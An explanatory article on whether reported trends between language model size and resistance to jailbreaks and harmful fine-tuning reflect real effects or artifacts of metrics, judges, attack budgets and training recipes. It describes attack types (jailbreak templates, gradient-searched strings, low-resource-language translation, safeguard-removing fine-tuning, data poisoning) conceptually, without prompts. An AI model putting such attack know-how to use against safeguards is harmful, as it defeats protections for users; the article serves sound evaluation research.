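# Are trends between model size and safety robustness artifacts of measurement?

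## What it means to say that safety robustness changes with model size

Safety robustness is how well a language model keeps to its trained refusals and instructions when someone tries to make it depart from them. Developers release models in sizes from under one billion parameters to several hundred billion, and researchers have studied for some years whether the larger ones are harder to subvert. Some report that larger models resist better, others that they resist worse or that size makes no difference. This disagreement may partly reflect real differences between models and between attacks, and partly measurement artifacts, which are features of a reported trend that come from the metric, the scoring, the attacker or the choice of models rather than from size.

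### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and "scale" here means the number of parameters. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model which requests to decline, usually with examples of harmful prompts and human or machine judgements about which of two responses is better. The model then declines requests that resemble those it learned to decline, which is called refusal.

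Size is only one part of this process, and recently a less dominant one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining compute. Two models of different sizes therefore tend to differ in many other ways.

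A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases together, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A training recipe is the data, objectives, safety training and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) used to make one model. Models in a family often share most of a recipe but seldom all of it.

### Jailbreaks, safeguard removal and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do something it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model's weights. In safeguard removal, the attacker changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning, until the model stops refusing. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, whereas anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt an open-weight model. Safeguard removal is therefore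 mostly a concern for open-weight models, although some developers also sell fine-tuning of their closed models.

Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning test different things, so there is no reason to expect model size to affect them alike. A jailbreak works when the model fails to extend its refusals to an unusual input, while harmful fine-tuning works when the model learns a new behaviour from the training examples. A model that learns quickly from few examples could resist jailbreaks because it learned its refusals thoroughly, but be vulnerable to fine-tuning because it learns harmful behaviour just as readily.

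The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, define it for a behaviour *y*, a target model *f* and a list of *N* attack prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ as

ASR = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response to the *i*-th prompt, and *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. An ASR of 30% means three in ten attack prompts worked. Other studies count harmful requests instead of prompts, and treat a request as broken if any of the many attempts at it succeeds.

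Each symbol depends on a choice the evaluator makes about the prompts, the number of attempts the attacker gets or what the judge should count. The number of attempts alone can make a model look safe or unsafe. In its Second Key Update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that resistance to attacks had improved during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. An ASR is hard to interpret without its attack budget (the attempts, optimisation steps or compute that the attacker may use on one request), and comparing two such figures across model sizes is even harder.

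### Three results that seem to disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families that ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that size alone did not reliably improve robustness, but larger models needed fewer examples to become robust when trained against attacks. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on data with a small share of harmful examples and found that the larger ones generally learned the harmful behaviour faster.

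All three could be right, because they study different things. The first covers jailbreaks of finished chat models, the second covers attacks mostly on classifiers such as spam filters, and the third covers changes to the weights. Summarizing each one as "bigger is safer" or "bigger is less safe" makes them seem to contradict each other when they may not.

### Existence, direction and shape

Statements about how safety robustness changes with model size often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that there is a trend, that it goes up or down, and that it is smooth or sudden.

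A plot can make a trend look better established than it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven released models and reported a rank correlation of −0.64 between parameter count and ASR, meaning that larger models tended to resist attacks better. With only seven models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, and this one had a *p*-value of 0.12. ASR also did not fall consistently with size. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an ASR of 30.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had one of 62.0%. The data are compatible with either a real trend or no trend. A null result from so few models would be equally weak evidence that size does not matter.

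Some studies find that larger models are more robust, and others find that they are less so. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts to each of twelve models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports the opposite trend for an attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for a disruptive string of text. Its success rate rose from 33.4% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 55.3% on one with 32 billion. The two studies used different models and different attacks, so neither result refutes the other.

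The shape of the trend matters most for predicting how the next size up will behave. A smooth trend across small models gives some basis for a prediction, but a sudden change gives very little. The dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly at some size, is largely about whether the model itself changes abruptly or the scoring method makes it look that way.

### The descriptive claim and the causal claim

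The statement that larger released models fall to jailbreaks less often only describes a pattern. It can be true even if the models' size does not cause the difference.

To see how, write *A*(*N*, *R*) for the attack success rate of a model with *N* parameters and recipe *R*. Comparing a small released model with a large one gives *A*(small, *R*₁) and *A*(large, *R*₂), since developers rarely hold the recipe fixed. The gap between them splits in two:

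*A*(large, *R*₂) − *A*(small, *R*₁) = [*A*(large, *R*₂) − *A*(small, *R*₂)] + [*A*(small, *R*₂) − *A*(small, *R*₁)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of changing the model's size with the recipe fixed, and the right-hand bracket measures the effect of changing the recipe with the size fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's 3-billion-parameter model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, and its 70-billion-parameter flagship, which received far more safety training, has an ASR of 15%. If the same training would have brought the small model down to 15% as well, the left-hand bracket is zero and the whole 45-point gap comes from the recipe. But to measure *A*(small, *R*₂), the small model's ASR under the flagship's recipe, someone usually has to train a new model, because none exists with that size and recipe.

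In Pal's study, other things varied along with model size. The models under 8 billion parameters ran locally in a compressed format that stores each weight in four bits, while the larger ones ran on commercial hosting services. The rules for sampling responses also differed between models, and the Llama "family" combined two small models from generation 3.2 with a large one from generation 3.1. Pal acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of size from that of serving, and that it lacks the decisive control, which is running one model both ways. A change of serving cannot explain the fall from 70.8% to 51.2% between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, because both ran on the same local set-up. But the much larger fall from 51.2% to 12.6% coincides with the move from local to hosted models.

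Among other models in the same study, parameter count was only loosely related to resistance. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4%, compared with 53.8% for a Llama model of nearly the same size, though part of that difference depends on how the judge treated incoherent replies. Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, had an ASR of 41.0%. A model's size is also not always a single number, since Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token.

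The causal claim is also ambiguous, because size can affect robustness indirectly. If developers give their largest models the most safety work because they are the largest, then size does in a sense affect robustness, through the developers' decisions. That may be enough to predict what the big laboratories will release next, as long as they keep doing this, but a developer who trains a larger model without the extra safety work should expect none of this benefit. Size can also act through training without changing anyone's decisions, if larger models learn more from the same safety examples. This is an effect of size too, but it appears only in models that get safety training.

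### Three tests for a reported trend

Three checks recur in what follows: scoring the same models with another metric, training different sizes by a matched recipe, and controlling for family.

The choice of metric can change how large a difference between models looks, or whether there seems to be much difference at all. Pal also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests that had no jailbreak. Adding jailbreaks raised ASR from 11.8% to 70.8% for the smallest Qwen model, a rise of 59.0 points, and from 1.8% to 12.6% for the largest, a rise of 10.8 points. In percentage points, the small model's increase is more than five times as large. The log-odds scale replaces a probability *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so it does not compress differences near 0 and 1. On that scale the increases are 2.90 and 2.06, and the small model's is only about 1.4 times as large. Neither scale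 is the single correct one, so a conclusion that holds on only one of them depends partly on the choice of scale.

A matched recipe addresses the causal question directly because it supplies the missing *A*(small, *R*₂). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recipes matter at a fixed size. The study used base models of one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes with three random seeds each (a seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data). Each base model received the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse a jailbreak, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for the remaining 19%. The intervals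 around these shares are wide (12% to 70% for the data), so the ranking of causes is uncertain, but none of the variation comes from size.

Even in matched experiments, one model per size is a noisy basis for a trend, because half of the variance remained among models that shared their data. The choice of attack adds to the noise. The best of 91 jailbreak templates against one model stayed the best in only 27% of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of their classifier experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found that in models without safety training, random factors such as the seed could outweigh a twofold change in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. "Matched" can mean equal numbers of examples or equal compute, which are different experiments because larger models take more compute to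 train on each example. Howe and colleagues found that larger models do better with equal examples and worse with equal compute.

Controlling for family is the cheaper option, since it works on models that already exist. The simplest version is a regression with a family fixed effect, a separate baseline for each family:

score = *α*(family) + *β* · log *N* + error

The slope *β* then depends only on comparisons among siblings. Without the baselines, a trend can come entirely from which developers build which sizes. For example, one developer's models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters might all have an ASR of 50%, while another's models of 8, 30 and 70 billion all have an ASR of 15%. ASR falls steeply with size across the six models, but the slope within each family is zero. This control cannot remove differences *between* siblings, such as the two generations in Pal's Llama group or extra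 safety training for the flagship. A trend may therefore remain after the family control but disappear under a matched recipe.

### Why the answer matters beyond the laboratory

Researchers study small models partly because they lack the compute to study larger ones. Howe and colleagues, for example, stopped at 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, which goes up to 72 billion. Applying such findings to the most capable systems means extrapolating, so an artifact in the trend leads to errors in forecasts about models that can do more damage when their safeguards fail. Errors about small models matter too, because many teams have limited hardware, as Pal points out, and deploy smaller models than they would like.

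Regulators make similar inferences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which measand limit compute, not parameter count. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers the few developers of such models a voluntary way to meet their obligations. Under the code, safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and developers can schedule lighter evaluations during development at points such as a given amount of training compute. Its glossary lists controlling for confounding variables as one way to show that an evaluation is valid, and the matched recipe and the family control both try to do this.

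The Code also allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already passed assessment, and to skip some duties, including giving outside evaluators access to it after release. One condition is that the new model score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. A smaller model from the same family will often meet that condition easily because it is less capable, and lower capability does limit the harm a jailbroken model can do. But the smaller model may refuse less reliably. In Pal's Qwen and Llama comparisons, the smaller models failed to refuse far more often. A separate condition requires that there be no known difference in safeguards or other characteristics likely to raise the risk materially. A developer who assumes that robustness carries over between sizes could easily misjudge whether a model meets this condition.

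## What the choice of metric can and cannot do to a trend

The best-developed argument that a metric can distort a scale trend comes from research on models' capabilities rather than their refusals. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's plots, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rises well above chance. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted these jumps. If safety robustness behaved the same way, it could appear or collapse at a size that nobody had yet tested.

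Wei and colleagues already suspected that the metric explained some of this. Exact match, a common way to score written answers, gives credit only when the whole output is right, so it can hide gradual gains on long answers. On six of the emergent tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even at model sizes where the usual scores were near chance. But they considered the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because abrupt gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

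### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one. Earlier research on scaling had found that average loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, so they assume

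loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *c* > 0 and *α* < 0.

Reversing the definition of loss gives the probability of getting one token right:

*p*(*N*) = exp(−loss(*N*)).

If an answer has *L* tokens, all of them must be right, and the errors are independent, then

accuracy(*N*) ≈ *p*(*N*)^*L* = exp(−*L* · loss(*N*)).

The table gives a worked example with invented numbers, assuming a five-token answer and a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

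| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The chance of getting one token right rises fastest among the small models. The chance of getting all five right barely changes up to 1 billion parameters and then rises sharply, although the models are the same. The last column, *L*(1 − *p*), approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output. This distance falls steadily as the models get larger.

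A small test makes the contrast look even sharper. The smallest model in the table answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so on a 200-question test it will almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability. Multiple-choice accuracy also produces jumps, because it gives full credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. On a two-option question, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1 but barely changes the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the actual answers.

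Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent. Their derivation also makes a bigger assumption, that loss on the particular task falls smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's loss on one answer is a different quantity from its pretraining loss, which averages over every token in every document. This average can fall smoothly even if models learn each skill abruptly, as long as they learn different skills at different sizes. The derivation therefore shows that smooth improvement *can* look sudden, but experiments are needed to determine whether this accounts for the published jumps.

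### Rescoring the same outputs

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its interface, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

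Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they reanalysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match, two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, accounted for over 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. That share alone is weak evidence, since it would also be high if most tasks used those two metrics. They reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps in performance seldom appear under the other metrics. In a more direct test, they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

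They also produced apparent emergence on purpose. The accuracy of small image networks at reading handwritten digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network read every digit in a batch correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. They say edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plot showing above-chance accuracy in small models uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Both points are fair, but neither undermines the mechanism Schaeffer and colleagues propose, because their formula predicts that exact-match accuracy will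 rise steeply.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found the same mechanism in newer models. It tested 19 models on multi-step problems, and scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every step except the last. In one set of problems, that last step was simple division, which is not a new ability. The study suggests that errors accumulate over the steps, so only models that make few errors at each step reach the right answer.

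### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Other abrupt changes remain under a different metric. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved versions of each throughout training. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. This threshold remained when they rescored the exam questions using either the probability of the correct option or the Brier score.

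The Brier score can improve without a model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a four-option question, a model that always assigns probability 1 to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the correct answers are spread evenly. A model that always assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, which is better, but its output contains no more information about the answers. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA test and conclude that the jump had not disappeared, because only the largest model beat chance. That conclusion depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

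Du and colleagues found that performance begins to improve only at a tipping point and then climbs gradually. The tipping point is a level of pretraining loss rather than a model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, so a small model trained for longer could reach it too. Two other studies report sharp changes under continuous metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found them in the probability of the correct answer on two standard question sets. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found them in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

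Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation, in which chance decides which models acquire an ability. They trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly solved the longer problems and one that mostly failed. If a share *q* of runs succeeds, the average score at that size is

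mean = *q* · (mean of successes) + (1 − *q*) · (mean of failures).

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the probability of success, *q*, rises from 10% to 40% to 70% over three sizes. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 36% to 63%. A researcher who trains one model per size gets only scores of 0% or 90%, and the curve jumps at the first size where the run happens to succeed.

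The runs still formed separate clusters when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by its worst token loss, a continuous metric with no pass mark. They found the same with Qwen2.5 models after randomly resetting part of each network and training the models further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, 80 restarts of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. The small model's losses also formed separate clusters (*p* < 0.001). The experiments used toy networks and partly reset models because training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much.

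Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a smaller share of runs succeeding. They call the U-shape an artifact of success probability, which is right if someone reads the dip as a decline in what successful networks can do. But the lower chance of success was a real effect of width in that range. In a study with one model per size, a reversal may just reflect an unlucky run.

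In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### The hindsight objection

Another objection is that researchers choose the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that the focus on linear metrics may be hindsight bias. People usually care about the nonlinear metric, since a program that is 95% correct may still not run, and it is unclear whether the linear metric can predict it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that a smooth measure makes learning predictable only if someone can identify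 it beforehand. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that even a smooth curve has a jump that matters in practice, at the point where it crosses the level of guessing.

The objection is strong against the claim that emergence is predictable but much weaker against the claim that the models changed gradually, because a measure chosen afterwards can still accurately describe what happened. Forecasting has made some progress since. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) registered its tests in advance, but its method needs a known internal precursor of the ability, which most capabilities of concern lack.

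The objection is even weaker for attack success rate (ASR), because the definition of ASR already contains a smooth quantity, the per-attempt success probability. This is the chance that one sampled response to one attack prompt is a success for the attacker. An evaluator can decide to report it before testing any model, rather than searching for a smooth quantity after the fact.

### From accuracy to attack success

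Even this probability can seem to change suddenly. For example, five models of increasing size might have log-odds of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 of giving a harmful response to the same attack prompt. The log-odds fall by 2 at each step. Converted to probabilities with *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), they become 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%, so the chance of a harmful response falls by 10 percentage points, then 38, 38 and 10. On a plot, this looks like a steep drop between two flatter stretches.

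The plateaus are misleading in different ways. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models and drew a straight line through 98% and 88% would predict 78% for the third, but the true figure is 50%. Someone who had tested only the two largest might conclude that robustness had levelled off. Yet one more equal step, to log-odds of −6, would cut the remaining risk from 1.8% to 0.25%, about a sevenfold reduction. That change would be almost invisible on the plot, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who serves millions of requests. The example shows only what happens if log-odds change evenly with size, and they may not.

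When attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over many sampled responses, it estimates *p*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The judge scores each response 0 or 1, but the expected average is linear in *p*. If *p* falls from 60% to 50% on a prompt, the expected ASR on that prompt falls by the same amount. The standard complaint about all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match therefore does not apply. Distortion enters when evaluators do something other than average over many samples.

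The simplest case is a single answer per prompt from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The model gives the same response each time, so each prompt scores either 0% or 100%. If the model's opening words decide between refusing and complying, a drop in the chance of complying from 51% to 49% changes the score from 100% to 0%. The five models above would score 100%, 100%, a tie, 0% and 0%. Averaging over many prompts makes the change more gradual because different prompts cross the halfway mark at different model sizes, but very similar prompts may all cross it at about the same size.

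A rubric with several conditions works like the five-token answer. Suppose a response counts only if it complies, is specific and is accurate, and that these three conditions are independent. If the chance of meeting each one falls from 80% to 50%, the attack success rate falls from 51% to 12.5%, so a drop of just over a third in each condition becomes a drop of about three-quarters in the score. Counting a request as broken if any of *k* independent attempts succeeds has the opposite effect, because it turns a per-attempt success rate of *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

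Finally, saturation hides differences near 0% and 100%. In 50 attempts, a model with a true rate of 1.8% has about a 40% chance of showing no successes, and one with a true rate of 0.25% has an 88% chance. Both may appear as zero on a plot, and a result of zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on such rare successes, where small evaluations leave much uncertainty. Separating the two models requires more attempts; switching to log-odds does not help, because the log-odds of an observed zero are minus infinity.

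### What rescoring preserves

All these distortions affect how steep a trend looks. Depending on what the evaluator averages, they may also make an improvement look like a deterioration.

If an attack on a single prompt is less likely to succeed against a large model than a small one, so that *p*(large) < *p*(small), then *g*(*p*(large)) < *g*(*p*(small)) for any increasing function *g*. Log-odds, *p*^*L* and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* are all increasing in *p*. A threshold can turn the difference into a tie but can't reverse it. So, apart from sampling error, no such rescoring can make the more robust model look less robust on that prompt.

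The same guarantee does not hold for averages over several prompts, because the average of *g*(*p*) generally differs from *g* of the average. Suppose there are two attack prompts. The small model responds harmfully to one 70% of the time and to the other 1% of the time. The large model responds harmfully to each 30% of the time.

| Score, averaged over the two prompts | Small model | Large model | More robust |
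|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt success probability | 35.5% | 30% | Large |
| Single greedy answer | 50% | 0% | Large |
| Log-odds | −1.87 | −0.85 | Small |
| Any success in ten attempts | 55% | 97% | Small |

Every row describes the same models, but the direction of the trend changes between rows. Log-odds give great weight to the difference between 1% and 30%, while the greedy score ignores it because both are below 50%. Neither answer is a mistake. A company worried about ordinary users who try an attack once may prefer the first row, and one worried about persistent attackers may prefer the last.

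Evaluators can check whether results are open to this kind of reversal by listing each model's attack success probabilities from highest to lowest and comparing the lists position by position. If one model's figure is never higher than the other's, no increasing rescoring can make that model look less robust. If the lists cross, as 70% and 1% cross with 30% and 30%, at least two thresholds will rank the models in opposite ways. Published averages do not contain enough information for this check, so evaluators need to release results by prompt. Crossing is a realistic possibility, because Chang and colleagues rarely found that the best jailbreak against one model was also the best against another trained on the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends separating tasks by difficulty and varying the prompts before claiming emergence,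 and the same precautions would expose a crossing.

Two scores can also show opposite trends because they measure different things. Suppose that, from a small model to a large one, the chance of complying with an attack falls from 90% to 60%, while the chance that a compliant answer is useful rises from 20% to 80%. A judge who counts every compliant answer reports that attacks succeed less often, while one who counts only useful answers reports a rise from 18% to 48%. No increasing function of the compliance rate could produce that reversal, because the second judge's score also depends on the model's capability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between different quantities of this sort.

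Continuous metrics carry the same risk. Du and colleagues criticise an earlier study for tracking only the probability of the correct option, because the wrong options may have become more probable too. An attack study could make a similar mistake by measuring only the log-probability of one fixed harmful reply. If larger models assign more probability to fluent text in general, that number could rise with size even if refusals also become more likely. A better continuous score would compare the probabilities of compliance and refusal.

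The mirage argument therefore applies mainly to a trend's sharpness. It applies to direction only when prompts differ enough for the sorted lists to cross, when a score combines quantities that move in different ways, or when saturation leaves too little difference to measure. Sometimes it does not explain the sharpness either. In Pal's Qwen2.5 results, ASR fell by about 17 points per tenfold increase in size between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and by 38 between 7 and 72 billion, a decline 2.2 times as steep. In log-odds, the three models' ASRs are 0.89, 0.05 and −1.94, and the second decline is 2.7 times as steep as the first. Because converting to log-odds makes the bend more pronounced, a real change between the models, or the move from local to hosted serving, is a more likely explanation than the choice of metric.

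## How a successful attack is scored

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on its judge, which can be a person, a program or another model. Many early studies used a program that searched the response for stock refusal phrases and recorded a success if it found none. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this a weak proxy, since a response can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Most newer judges are language models that read the request and the response, but they differ in what they require for a success.

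Different scoring methods can give very different results for the same attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into less common languages such as Zulu. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a phrase search, but in only 4 of 150 according to a language model with a stricter rubric. In 31 of its 50 responses, one of the tested models, Vicuna, had just translated the request back into English.

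The scoring method can also change which model looks safer. Against an attack that automatically rewords requests, Llama 2 had an ASR of 60% and Vicuna 44% when a fine-tuned classifier scored the responses, but 8% and 34% under the rubric. The two procedures also differed in how they selected among several responses to the same request, so the judges' standards may not explain the whole reversal. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so size does not explain any of it.

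### Willingness and ability

An attacker gets useful help only from a model that is both willing and able to give it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a rubric that covers both. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

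score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both qualities. The table applies the formula to two invented models that refuse equally often.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks refused | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity of its answers (1 to 5) | 2 | 4 |
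| Convincingness of its answers (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Average score when it answers | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Average score over all attacks | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The large model's score is more than twice as high, although it refuses just as often. The gap widens when a response must pass a threshold to count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5. If every answer had the average quality shown here, that rule would give an ASR of 0% for the small model and 40% for the large one.

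Some attacks also make it harder for the model to answer well. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, choosing a model trained not to refuse so that differences in score would reflect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions. These experiments did not vary model size, but they suggest that a small model could look robust because it fails to follow a complicated attack prompt that a larger model understands.

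The rubric measures usefulness to an attacker well. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, it overestimated the human score by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a phrase search overestimated it by 0.48. But a study of whether size affects refusals needs to report the refusal rate separately.

### HarmBench's copyright exception

HarmBench uses two standards of success, which give different trends with model size. For most behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success, so code for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if it has errors. They chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its capabilities. For the 100 behaviours that ask for copyrighted text, a program instead compares the response with hashes (digital fingerprints) of the original and records a success only if the response contains the text.

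HarmBench found no correlation between model size and attack success rate (ASR), but this holds only for requests where an attempt counted as a success. On the copyright requests, where the model had to reproduce the text, ASR rose in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that smaller models cannot reproduce the text even when they do not refuse.

This comparison is a natural experiment because the same models appear on both sides, but the type of request changes along with the scoring rule. Developers may train their models less thoroughly to refuse copyright requests than malware requests, and that difference could vary with model size. Rescoring the copyright responses for attempts would help identify the cause. If attempts stayed flat across sizes while successful reproductions increased, the likely cause would be ability.

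A score that counts attempts still depends partly on the model's ability. HarmBench does not count vague or very short answers, and it counts a response to a request for code only if the response contains actual code. These rules probably matter little for models with 7 billion parameters, the smallest in HarmBench's size comparison, but a model with half a billion may be too weak to produce a recognisable attempt.

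### Requests the model would have answered anyway

An ASR can also include failures that the attack did not cause. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which models had "success" rates of 31% to 52% before any attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model with weak safety training can also comply with clearly harmful requests without an attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the rubric judge scored Vicuna as complying with 24% of the unmodified requests and Llama 2 with none.

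Suppose a model complies with a share *b* of requests without an attack, still complies with them under attack, and gives in to the attack on a share *a* of the rest. Then

ASR = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *a*

If *a* is 20% for both a small and a large model, but *b* is 30% for the small one and 5% for the large one, their ASRs are 44% and 24%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from requests that the small model would have answered without the attack.

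Solving the same formula for *a* corrects for failures before the attack. This correction lowers each model's ASR in Pal's Qwen2.5 results by less than 5 points, so these failures explain very little of the fall in ASR as model size increases.

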